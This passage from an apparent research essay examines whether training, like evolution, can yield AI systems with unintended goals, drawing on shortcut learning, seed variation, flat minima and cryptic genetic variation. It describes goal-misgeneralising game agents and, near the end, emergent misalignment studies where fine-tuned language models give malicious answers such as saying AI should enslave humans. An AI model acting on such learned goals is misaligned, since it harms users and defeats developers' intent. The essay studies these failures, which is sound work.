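An engineer who discovers that a network relies on the boxes might fine-tune it on pictures without any. Lubana and colleagues tried this with networks first trained on 47,500 pictures, 60 to 90% of which had boxes. They then fine-tuned on 2,500 pictures without boxes. These are the accuracies, in percent, for CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original pictures had boxes:

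| Method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Box kept, picture swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

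In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignores boxes should score about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. After ordinary fine-tuning with medium steps, the network recognised three-quarters of the pictures without boxes. But when a picture had a box, the network's answer usually matched the box, even if the picture showed something else. An engineer who tested it only on pictures without boxes would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had solved the problem.

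The door example shows how this can happen. If the network starts at u = 0.1 and v = 0.3 and is fine-tuned only on blue doors, the redness input is always zero, so the loss is (u − 1)² and its slope with respect to v is zero. Training raises u to 1 and leaves v at 0.3. The network then recognises blue doors perfectly but still outputs 0.9 for a red object that is not a door. Examples without the cue never penalise the network for following it. Training on red and blue doors together, as in the earlier example, avoids this problem.

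Fine-tuning sometimes removed the network's reliance on boxes. Fine-tuning with large steps did this, but with only 2,500 pictures the network also lost much of its accuracy on clean ones. The reliance also disappeared when every picture in the original training set had a box, probably because the network had learned nothing else that it could use on clean pictures. In both cases, there was a barrier on the straight line between the old and new weights. When there was no barrier, the network generally kept relying on the boxes.

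Lubana and colleagues used this pattern to design a method called connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds two terms to the usual loss on clean pictures. The first pushes the loss up towards 1 at points on the straight line back to the old weights, which creates a barrier. The second brings the network's average internal responses to each class with boxes closer to those without boxes. The resulting network was right about as often with boxes in random places as with no boxes, and when the picture changed, it followed the box no more often than chance. Training from scratch on the 2,500 clean pictures gave only 47.5% accuracy, so the method kept much of what the original network had learned.

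The barrier alone does not determine what the network will rely on next. In one set of experiments, the cue was a picture of clothing attached to the photograph in 80% of the original training examples. With the barrier term but not the other one, the network's accuracy was 71.3% on pictures without the cue and only 20.1% on pictures with a correct cue, because it had learned to avoid the answer the cue suggested. The full method worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With boxes on 90% of the original pictures, the fine-tuned network still followed the box 46% of the time. The method also needs pictures both with and without the cue, so someone must already know what the cue is.

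### The same training with a different seed

Lubana and colleagues gave their networks different data, so the networks unsurprisingly learned different things. The evolution argument works only if one set of data permits several solutions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by repeating the same training many times, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines details such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

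A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. When the data don't determine which features a network relies on, networks from the same procedure can fail in different ways. A different problem arises when the training data make a shortcut useful. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and one network learned to rely on the marks. If the marks carry information that the rest of the picture lacks, every well-trained network should learn to use them.

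In their main test on images, they trained 50 networks to recognise photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection. The average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation between networks of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as much. A network's rank on the ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its rank on the altered ones. Some of the other changes increased the spread between networks much less. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, although two networks gave different answers to half of the pictures. Part of that disagreement arose because the pictures were hard, since networks that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers.

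The same thing happened in a system for detecting eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The versions differed more on this camera than on the ordinary test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (how closely their confidence matched their accuracy) on all four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

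Choosing the best network after testing helps only if its advantage carries over to other data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies networks that can be proven to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. For handwritten digits, networks trained from different random seeds ranked similarly on two test sets, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

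Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, connected differences between seeds to the shape of the loss landscape. They examined 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in their random seed. A test set called HANS detects networks that only check whether the two sentences share words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", but such a network would classify it as an implication because the words match.

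The researchers measured the barriers on the straight lines between all pairs of networks and found two groups, with low barriers within each group and higher ones between them. On ordinary sentences, the larger group averaged 84.4% accuracy and the smaller one, with 12 networks, averaged 83.9%. On HANS pairs where the sentences share words but the first does not imply the second, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. Both did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, but the smaller group relied on shared words much more heavily. Matching the hidden units did not suggest that the two groups were the same solutions with their units in a different order.

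A curved path still joined networks from different groups. Along that path, the loss stayed nearly constant on ordinary sentences but rose to a peak on the difficult HANS pairs. This is close to what Lubana and colleagues found with boxes, although here nobody had planted a cue or changed the data.

However, the two groups did not score quite equally in training conditions. The gap was only half a percentage point, but it was clear because accuracy varied so little within each group. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, the groups differed more consistently on ordinary questions than on difficult ones. The strongest case of equal scores comes from a third task, judging grammar, but the second group there contained only one of the 48 networks. The groups also depended on how the networks were trained. They largely vanished when the researchers trained the last layer first, and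 they were not visible in RoBERTa, which has the same design but longer initial training and also did better on HANS.

### Larger language models

The RoBERTa results raise the possibility that more training makes the solutions more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much language models' predictions of the next word differed from seed to seed during training. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, while the smaller ones never converged again. Predictions agreed more on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more content.

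Two other studies also found a good deal of agreement between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares, on 34 grammatical phenomena, models trained with three seeds under 96 training set-ups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061, with a median of 0.020. For models well above chance, these gaps correspond to accuracy differences of about three percentage points and one percentage point, respectively. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), small language models trained with four seeds developed very similar large-scale internal structure.

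Grammar and common words appear often in training data, so we would expect models to agree on them. The evolution argument is more about situations that are rare in training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports earlier work by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one training run, differing only in their final data, refused requests alike after one kind of further training but differently after another. Two models that perform equally well on a test may therefore respond differently to further training.

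These studies are strong evidence that networks with equal scores can behave differently in new conditions. They are much weaker evidence that the networks could do anything at all. Most of the networks agree about most things, and they disagree mainly where the data fit more than one answer.

### When the difference is a goal

A classifier that follows the wrong cue makes mistakes, but it doesn't pursue a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the evolution argument because it studies agents, which learn to choose actions that bring reward. An agent can fail in new conditions because it can no longer act competently, or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call the second failure goal misgeneralisation.

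Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that sought coins would have earned just as much in training.

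An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A different agent was rewarded for opening chests with keys and trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect more than it could use. This case most closely resembles human appetites, because keys really were useful for getting the reward, just as food was useful for having children.

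To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues ask which of two explanations makes the agent's path τ more probable:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R), and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first number is the probability of the path summed over every possible goal R, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand, η(R). The second is the same kind of sum over fixed rules of behaviour d, which need not aim at anything. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first number is larger than the second. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 7% for a path on which the agent got stuck after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so in CoinRun and the mazes the researchers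 judged the goal from the behaviour.

Test scores can be misleading about which goal an agent has learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with coins at the end of levels still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it could be anywhere. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way, and better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. A low score could also reflect lost skill rather than a different goal, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks whether agents that miss the real goal still do well at the suspected substitute. It finds that they retain enough skill to pursue it.

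These networks are also less unified than the word "goal" implies. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. The part that estimates reward gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. An agent can also run right competently without representing "right" as a goal, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate a mesa-optimizer, the inner search for plans that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

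Unlike the BERT networks, these agents failed in the same way with every seed that Langosco and colleagues tried. Seeking the coin and running right worked equally well in training, but training reliably produced agents that ran right. The existence of an equally good alternative supports the second step of the evolution argument, but chance explains little about which behavior the agents learned.

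Small changes to training sometimes helped a lot. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also learned to find coins elsewhere. The maze agent needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within a region near the corner, the agent kept using location until that region was quite large.

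Later work examines the question in other systems. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a case in which Gopher, a DeepMind language model, had to evaluate expressions and ask for any missing values. It asked a redundant question even when it had them all. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 new environments, to find out whether an agent's training predicts how it will behave there. If it does, having many equally good solutions is much less worrying, because developers could choose the training to produce the goal they want.

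### Genotypes that differ only in a new environment

A fitness landscape describes fitness in one environment. When the environment changes, each genotype keeps its position but its height, or fitness, may change, so genotypes that were equally fit can become unequal. Biologists call such hidden differences cryptic genetic variation. A change in the rest of the genome can also reveal them. In fruit flies, a protein called Hsp90 hides the effects of many mutations. According to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, stress releases those effects and flies with unusual bodies appear.

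Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, tested whether such variation helps a population adapt. They used an unusually heat-tolerant ribozyme from the bacterium *Azoarcus* that cuts and joins RNA. In each of ten generations, they introduced about one mutation per molecule and kept only molecules that could still do the original job. They evolved two populations this way, one with a chemical that makes RNA less stable. By the end, fewer than 1% of the sampled molecules had no mutations, but neither population had become significantly better or worse at the job.

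They then changed the substrate, the molecule that the ribozyme acts on, by replacing the phosphate group at the cutting point with one containing sulphur. The two lines each continued from about 10¹³ molecules, and a third started from the original population, which had not built up these mutations. By the fifth generation, the two lines with hidden variation had adapted about eight times and six times as fast as the third.

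Much of the improvement in one line came from a combination of four mutations. Molecules with all four cut the new substrate at 0.46 per minute, more than twice the original rate of 0.20. On the old substrate, three of the mutations made no significant difference alone and one was harmful. No molecule sampled before the switch had all four, but many already had two or three. Drifting across the old landscape had brought part of the population close to a high point on the new one. In the line that started without hidden variation, only three sampled molecules had all four mutations after eight generations.

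The most successful genotype in the other line could not cut the new substrate by itself. It worked only when an active ribozyme was also present, so its fitness depended on the other molecules present. A fixed map from genotypes to fitness does not allow for this.

In *Environmental Change Exposes Beneficial Epistatic Interactions in a Catalytic RNA* (2012), Hayden and Wagner later found that the effect of swapping one base pair depended on both the environment and the rest of the sequence. Proteins behave similarly. The review describes an experiment in which bacteria accumulated mutations that had no effect on the function of a yellow fluorescent protein, and this hidden variation helped them evolve a green one. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes* (2019), Baier, Hong and colleagues selected four related enzymes for the same new function.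 The results differed between enzymes, and one that started out poorly eventually overtook the others.

Varied goals can help evolving populations adapt to new conditions, much as placing a few coins at random helped the agents. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) simulated the evolution of logic circuits and RNA structures under goals that changed from time to time but always combined the same smaller tasks. The simulated organisms adapted quickly to new combinations of those tasks. In both cases, the variety helped because it exposed the parts of the problem that would matter later.

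### Is contraception the same thing?

Contraception changed the environment in which human desires affect reproduction. Suppose that some people want only sex, while others want sex and children, and that before contraception both groups had four children on average, so selection favored neither. Suppose that with contraception the first group has one child on average and the second has three. If children always inherited their parents' desires, the second group would grow from 10% of the population to 25% in one generation. The numbers are invented and real inheritance is much weaker, but any inherited difference of this sort would be cryptic variation in the ordinary sense of the term.

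But this is a difference between people, and the evolution argument is about something nearly all people share. Neither kind of person in the example aims to spread their genes. Those who want children usually want to raise and love them, and would not be satisfied to learn that a stranger was carrying their DNA. To find cryptic variation in the goal itself, we would need to compare them with people who did aim at genetic fitness, did equally well in ancestral conditions and now behave differently, and no such group is available.

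The ribozymes are also a poor model of what happened to human motives. A ribozyme that meets a new substrate may cut it more slowly, but it is not pursuing a different goal. By the test Langosco and colleagues use, it is a device whose performance has changed. People who use contraception are still very capable. They plan ahead, sometimes for years, to have sex or a family of a certain size, and they succeed. Langosco and colleagues offer human desires for food and love as examples of proxies for fitness, and the agent that runs past the coin is a closer match for contraception than Hayden's ribozymes are.

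Even that match is incomplete, because none of these experiments includes an agent that understands what its training rewarded and competently pursues something else. The CoinRun agent had not learned that its reward came from coins, and more varied levels would probably have taught it. Many people, by contrast, know what selection favoured and still don't want it, which is the part of the human case that Soares stresses.

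## Which of the equally good solutions does each search prefer?

The CoinRun agents showed that a search can strongly favour one of several solutions that score equally well. The third step of the evolution argument adds that the search's preferences are not the designer's. Equal scores can't explain a preference, so it must come from something else, such as how the search moves or how many solutions of each kind there are.

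### Where a population gathers on a neutral network

Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999) showed in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* that a large population does not spread evenly over a neutral network, even though all the genotypes in the network are equally fit.

Take a chain of three genotypes, A–B–C, where single mutations lead from A to B and from B to C, and all other mutations are lethal. A and C have one neutral neighbour each, and B has two. In an evenly spread population, the average is (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 4/3. But B's mutants survive twice as often as those of A or C, so B leaves more descendants. At equilibrium, the share P of each genotype s satisfies

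⟨d⟩ × P(s) = the sum of the shares of s's neutral neighbours,

where ⟨d⟩ is the average number of neutral neighbours in the population. If A and C each have a share x and B has a share y, then ⟨d⟩x = y and ⟨d⟩y = 2x. Together these give ⟨d⟩² = 2, so ⟨d⟩ = √2, or about 1.41. B makes up 41% of the population, and A and C make up 29% each.

The same equations apply to any neutral network. The network's adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of genotypes that a single mutation connects and a 0 for every other pair. Its largest eigenvalue is ⟨d⟩, and the matching eigenvector gives the shares. Neither depends on the mutation rate or the fitness of the network if the population is large enough.

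Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the result on 51,028 RNA sequences of 18 letters that fold into the same shape. Each sequence has 54 neighbours, of which 12.0 are neutral on average. The largest eigenvalue is 15.7. Large simulated populations settled at an average of 15.7 neutral neighbours, whether they started from a sequence with 5 or one with 24.

The effect disappears when the population size times the mutation rate is far below one. The whole population then shares one genotype at a time. If a mutant is lethal, the population keeps its current genotype. It therefore visits every genotype equally often, and the average returns to 12.0.

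Bloom, Lu and colleagues confirmed this with real proteins in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007). They mutated a cytochrome P450 enzyme and kept the variants with at least 75% of the original activity. In 22 lines they kept a single protein at a time, and in one large population they tested 435 mutants every generation. By the end, 50% of new mutants still worked in the large population, compared with 39% in the single-protein lines. The proteins from the large population were also more stable.

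Bloom and colleagues expect the same preference in many viruses and some bacteria. In humans and other multicellular organisms, they think the population size times the mutation rate is probably too small to produce it. So although the preference is real, it is unlikely to explain anything about human motives.

### Survival of the flattest

If mutations are frequent enough, robustness can even beat faster reproduction. In a model from Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, strain A copies itself 10% faster than strain B, but its mutations are harmful twice as often. With μ mutations per copy, the growth rates are

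1.1 × e^(−0.4μ) for A, and e^(−0.2μ) for B.

At μ = 0.2, A grows at 1.02 and B at 0.96, so A wins. At μ = 1, A grows at 0.74 and B at 0.82, so B wins. They grow at the same rate when μ = 0.48.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested this prediction with computer programs that copy themselves, make errors and compete for processing time. The researchers evolved each of 40 ancestral programs in two environments that were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate. In 12 of the 40 resulting pairs, the program evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the other. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in all 12 pairs the slower one won once the rate was high enough. In two of the pairs, according to Wilke and Adami,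 the program that lost at high rates copied itself more than ten times as fast as the winner without mutations. The slower programs occupied lower but flatter peaks, so mutations did less harm to their offspring.

It is less clear whether this happens in nature. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and found the same switch. But when they varied the starting conditions, the switch happened at an average of 2.0 mutations per genome instead of 1.4. Even RNA viruses, which mutate unusually fast, typically have about one mutation per genome or fewer. A later study, *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy*, found that digital organisms could stay on a high, narrow peak if their genes interacted less and each affected fewer traits.

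*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, a paper on viral evolution, argues that robustness is a component of fitness, just as copying speed is. That seems right, because an organism whose offspring mostly die isn't very fit, however many it has. The phrase "survival of the flattest" therefore seems misleading, since it suggests that selection favors robustness at the expense of fitness.

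### How noise moves a network along a valley

The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² has zero loss everywhere on the curve ab = 1. This valley is flattest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Gradient descent stops where it first reaches the valley. Ordinary SGD does too, because a network that fits every example exactly has zero slope on every batch.

This changes if the trainer adds a fresh random error to the correct answers at every step, a technique known as label noise. Suppose that the target is 1 + ε instead of 1, where ε is random and averages zero, and write r for the current error, ab − 1 − ε. A step with multiplier η changes a to a − 2ηbr and b to b − 2ηar. Squaring both and subtracting gives

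new (a² − b²) = (1 − 4η²r²) × old (a² − b²).

With exact labels, r becomes zero in the valley and a² − b² stops changing. Label noise keeps moving r away from zero, and each time the difference between a² and b² shrinks. On the curve ab = 1, that difference is zero only at the two flattest points. With η = 0.1 and ε = ±0.5, the difference shrinks by 1 to 2% per step, so a network that starts at (2, 0.5) hovers around (1, 1) after a few hundred steps.

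Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove that something similar happens in networks generally. Label noise makes SGD behave as if it were descending

L(θ) + λR(θ), with λ = ησ²/B,

where L is the ordinary loss, σ is the size of the noise and B is the number of examples in a batch. The extra term R penalises sharpness. For small steps, it is a quarter of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and larger steps penalise the steepest directions even more. Their theorem guarantees only that SGD comes close to a point where this combined loss is level. For one class of networks, *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that it comes close to the flattest solution of all.

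The drift can change what a network does on new inputs. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues trained small networks to pass a curve through 12 points (*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, 2019). Without label noise, five random starts led to five clearly different curves, all with zero training error. With label noise, ten random starts led to nearly the same simple curve with few unnecessary bends. These networks fitted the points quickly, then took much longer to simplify the curve.

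Few developers deliberately add errors to their labels, so it matters whether other kinds of noise have the same effect. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on data that contain two contradictory copies of every example. They suggest that any data that are hard enough to fit might cause a similar drift. Text seems hard enough to fit, since the same opening words continue differently in different documents, but their proof doesn't cover it.

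A neural network drifting along a valley in the loss landscape resembles a population gathering on a neutral network. Both processes depend on constant disturbance, and both lead to places where disturbance does less harm. But a population gets there because its fragile members leave fewer descendants, which requires many members at once, while a single neural network can drift there on its own.

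### Does flatness explain good generalisation?

Many researchers have thought that flat minima explain why trained networks do well on new data. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that the weights at a flat minimum don't need to be very precise, so describing the network takes fewer bits, and that networks with simpler descriptions tend to generalise better.

The two-weight network is a problem for this idea, because its minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) generalise equally well although the second is about fifty times as sharp. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that the same rescaling can make minima arbitrarily sharp in a common type of deep network. Other researchers responded with measures of sharpness that rescaling does not affect.

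Those measures have not settled whether flatter minima generalise better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) applied them to image classifiers trained with and without standard techniques for improving generalisation. Networks trained with these techniques were often sharper and generalised better, even when the technique was sharpness-aware minimisation, which is designed to find flat minima. Among networks trained without any of the techniques, flatter ones tended to generalise better. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that sharpness-aware minimisation can generalise poorly even on smooth convex problems, which are among the simplest in optimisation.

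Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 1%, 10% or all of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. All of these networks fit the 1% sample, so all of them are good solutions on that sample's landscape. Those trained on more data recognise new digits much better, but on the small-sample landscape their minima are sharp and occupy far less volume. A region that is twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume, so in a large network even modest differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. Training on the small sample never found the better solutions, presumably because they occupy so little volume.

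With more data, all the minima shrink, but those that generalise badly shrink faster. The pattern did not hold in two other tasks, one of them modular arithmetic, where the minima that training found were smaller than the ones from larger datasets. Still, the result shows that a search's preference for large, flat regions can lead to a worse solution.

### Fit against number

Volume can also outweigh a small advantage in fit. In 2005, Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh worked out when this happens in evolution. They assumed that mutations are rare, so that the whole population shares one genotype at a time, and that mutations in both directions are equally likely. In a standard model with N organisms, the long-run share of time that the population spends at a genotype of fitness f is proportional to

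f^(N−1).

Physicists use the same kind of formula for the chance that a system is in a state with a given energy. The negative logarithm of fitness corresponds to energy, and a larger population corresponds to a lower temperature.

Suppose that one genotype is 1% fitter than ten others, which all share a second phenotype. A population of 101 organisms spends 1.01¹⁰⁰ = 2.7 times as much time at the fitter genotype as at any one of the ten, but 3.7 times as much time at the ten combined as at the fitter one. A population of 1,001 spends about 2,100 times as much time at the fitter genotype as at the ten combined. Small populations therefore tend to have phenotypes that many genotypes produce, while large populations tend to have fit ones.

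Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes a very similar trade-off in networks. It considers a Bayesian learner, which gives each weight setting a probability according to how well it fits the data. For a region of weights around some solution, the total probability is proportional to e^(−F), where

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the solution and λ is its learning coefficient (a different quantity from the λ in the label-noise formula). The learning coefficient measures how quickly the region shrinks as the fit must get closer, with the volume whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinking roughly as ε^λ. For an ordinary bowl with d weights, λ is d/2. The line of solutions in the door example has two weights, but its λ is only 1/2 because moving along the line does not change the loss.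 Twice the learning coefficient is therefore a kind of effective dimension.

Compare a simple solution with a loss of 0.01 and λ = 1 to a more complicated one with a loss of zero and λ = 5. The solution with the lower F is the more probable:

| Training examples | F of the simple solution | F of the complicated solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 + 6.9 = 16.9 | 34.5 | simple |
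| 10,000 | 100 + 9.2 = 109.2 | 46.1 | complicated |

When a learner has more examples, or a population has more organisms, fit matters more and the number of alternative solutions matters less. This agrees with what Fan and colleagues saw when they added data to MNIST.

SGD is not a Bayesian learner, though, so the theory may not predict where training ends. Huang and Deng describe the noise in SGD as a kind of temperature and flat minima as states of high entropy. They warn that this noise varies with direction and with position on the landscape, so training need not settle into any distribution of this form.

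### Why simple outcomes are common

Far more genotypes lead to some outcomes than to others. In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, the 16.8 million RNA sequences of 12 letters fold into 47 shapes. The 20 rarest shapes together account for less than 0.07% of the sequences. Even if one of them were very useful, it might never appear in a population.

The common outcomes also tend to be simple. Iain Johnston, Ard Louis and colleagues argued in 2022 that this helps explain why so many biological structures are symmetric. A symmetric cluster of proteins needs instructions for one part and a rule for repeating it, so many genotypes can produce it and the rest of the sequence is free to vary. Mutation therefore keeps producing symmetric structures, whether or not symmetry is useful. The chance that a random genotype produces outcome x has an upper limit of

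2^(−aK(x) − b),

where K(x) is roughly the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b depend on the system. If a is 1, then ten extra bits of description lower the limit by a factor of about a thousand. Because it is only an upper limit, some simple outcomes can still be rare.

Louis and other colleagues found the same tendency in neural networks. In 2019, they gave small networks random weights and recorded which function of seven yes-or-no inputs each one computed. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so if all were equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different ones. But simple functions came up repeatedly. This suggests that training might find simple solutions largely because so many weight settings produce them. Fan and colleagues cite some support for this from small versions of MNIST, where random weights that happened to fit the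 data generalised about as well as trained ones.

For Wilson, this preference is why a very flexible network can still generalise. He calls it a soft inductive bias, since it makes complicated solutions unlikely without ruling them out. He also gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new examples exceeds the error rate on n training examples by no more than

√[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

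where K is the length in bits of the network's shortest description. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and trains on a million examples, the limit is about six percentage points, with 99% confidence.

But the guarantee applies only to new examples of the same kind as the training data. A network trained on red doors could satisfy it by recognising redness, so the guarantee does little to answer the evolution argument.

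### When the broad solution is the easy one

Emergent misalignment is a recent example of a simple solution that developers did not want. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a class on computer security. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues later produced a similar effect by training models to stop refusing requests in a single area (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*). *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who were asked in a survey to predict the result did not foresee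 it.

Some of the same researchers had already investigated why models learn the broad lesson. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The model still became broadly misaligned when they mixed in good advice on other subjects until bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. When they added enough good advice to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

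They did eventually get a narrow solution by adding a penalty whenever the model's predictions on other subjects moved away from those of the original model. Both solutions were small additions to one layer, with the original weights left alone, which made them easy to compare:

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | about 60% | up to 65% |
| Misaligned answers to general questions | about 40% | 0% |
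| Lowest training loss | lower | higher |
| Size of the weight change at that loss | usually smaller | usually larger |
| Effect of random noise in the added weights | loss rises more slowly | loss rises faster |

The difference in noise tolerance is a difference in flatness, as discussed in the earlier sections. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution became the general one.

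The two solutions were not equally good, although this is often taken as a case of training choosing between equally good ones. The general solution fits the medical examples better, so plain descent would lead to it even without a preference for flat or simple solutions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* supports this. It tested 29 schedules for changing the step size during training, and none produced a model with better general behaviour and a similar or lower training loss.

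Oddly, a generally malicious model is better at giving bad medical advice than a narrow one. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and that its mistakes add a lot to its loss. If the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.9, its average loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.11. If the narrow model gives bad answers a probability of 0.95 when it classifies the question as medical, but only 0.01 in the 5% of cases where it doesn't, its average loss is 0.28. That is more than twice as high, although the narrow model does better on 95% of the questions. A reader objected that language models are very good at identifying medical questions and could err on the side of classifying questions as medical. The researchers agreed that they had not yet explained why the general solution is more stable.

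### Simple goals and intended goals

In these experiments, the easy solution was broader than the training data required. This was harmful because the data were bad, but the same tendency could help a developer whose data are good. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Evans raises the possibility of "emergent alignment", where training on narrow good behaviour makes a model better in general. If being honest everywhere is simpler than being honest only about medicine, a preference for simplicity will favour the general honesty the developer wanted.

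There is no general reason for the preference to match the developer's purpose, however. The valley in the original door example is equally flat along its whole length, so drift towards flatness favours neither doors nor redness. Now change the design, so that one weight u still responds to doors, but the signal for redness passes through two weights, a and b, one after the other. If both inputs are 1 for a red door, the loss is

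(u + ab − 1)².

Where the loss is zero, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is 2(1 + a² + b²). The flattest solution has a = b = 0 and u = 1, so drift from label noise would lead to a network that recognises doors. If the engineer had swapped the two inputs, the same drift would lead to one that recognises redness. The drift favours whichever feature the design makes easier to use, and the engineer may have chosen the design for unrelated reasons.

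Which solution training favors also depends on the concepts a model has already learned. Turner and colleagues suspect that general misalignment is easy to learn because the model formed an efficient representation of it during its earlier training on text. Unlike early humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness, a language model probably has some concept of what its developers want, which could make that goal easier to learn. But it probably also has a concept of what a human rater will approve of. If the raters never make a mistake in the training data, the two goals fit equally well, and it is hard to say in advance which is simpler. Examples in which the rater is wrong and the model is rewarded for being right would distinguish the two goals.

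## Does history decide the outcome, and can it be undone?

The fourth step of the evolution argument is the claim that chance strongly influences which of several possible solutions a search reaches, and that the result is hard to change afterwards. Biologists call this dependence on past accidents historical contingency. Stephen Jay Gould made the idea famous in 1989 with a thought experiment about replaying the tape of life. He doubted that anything like humans would appear a second time.

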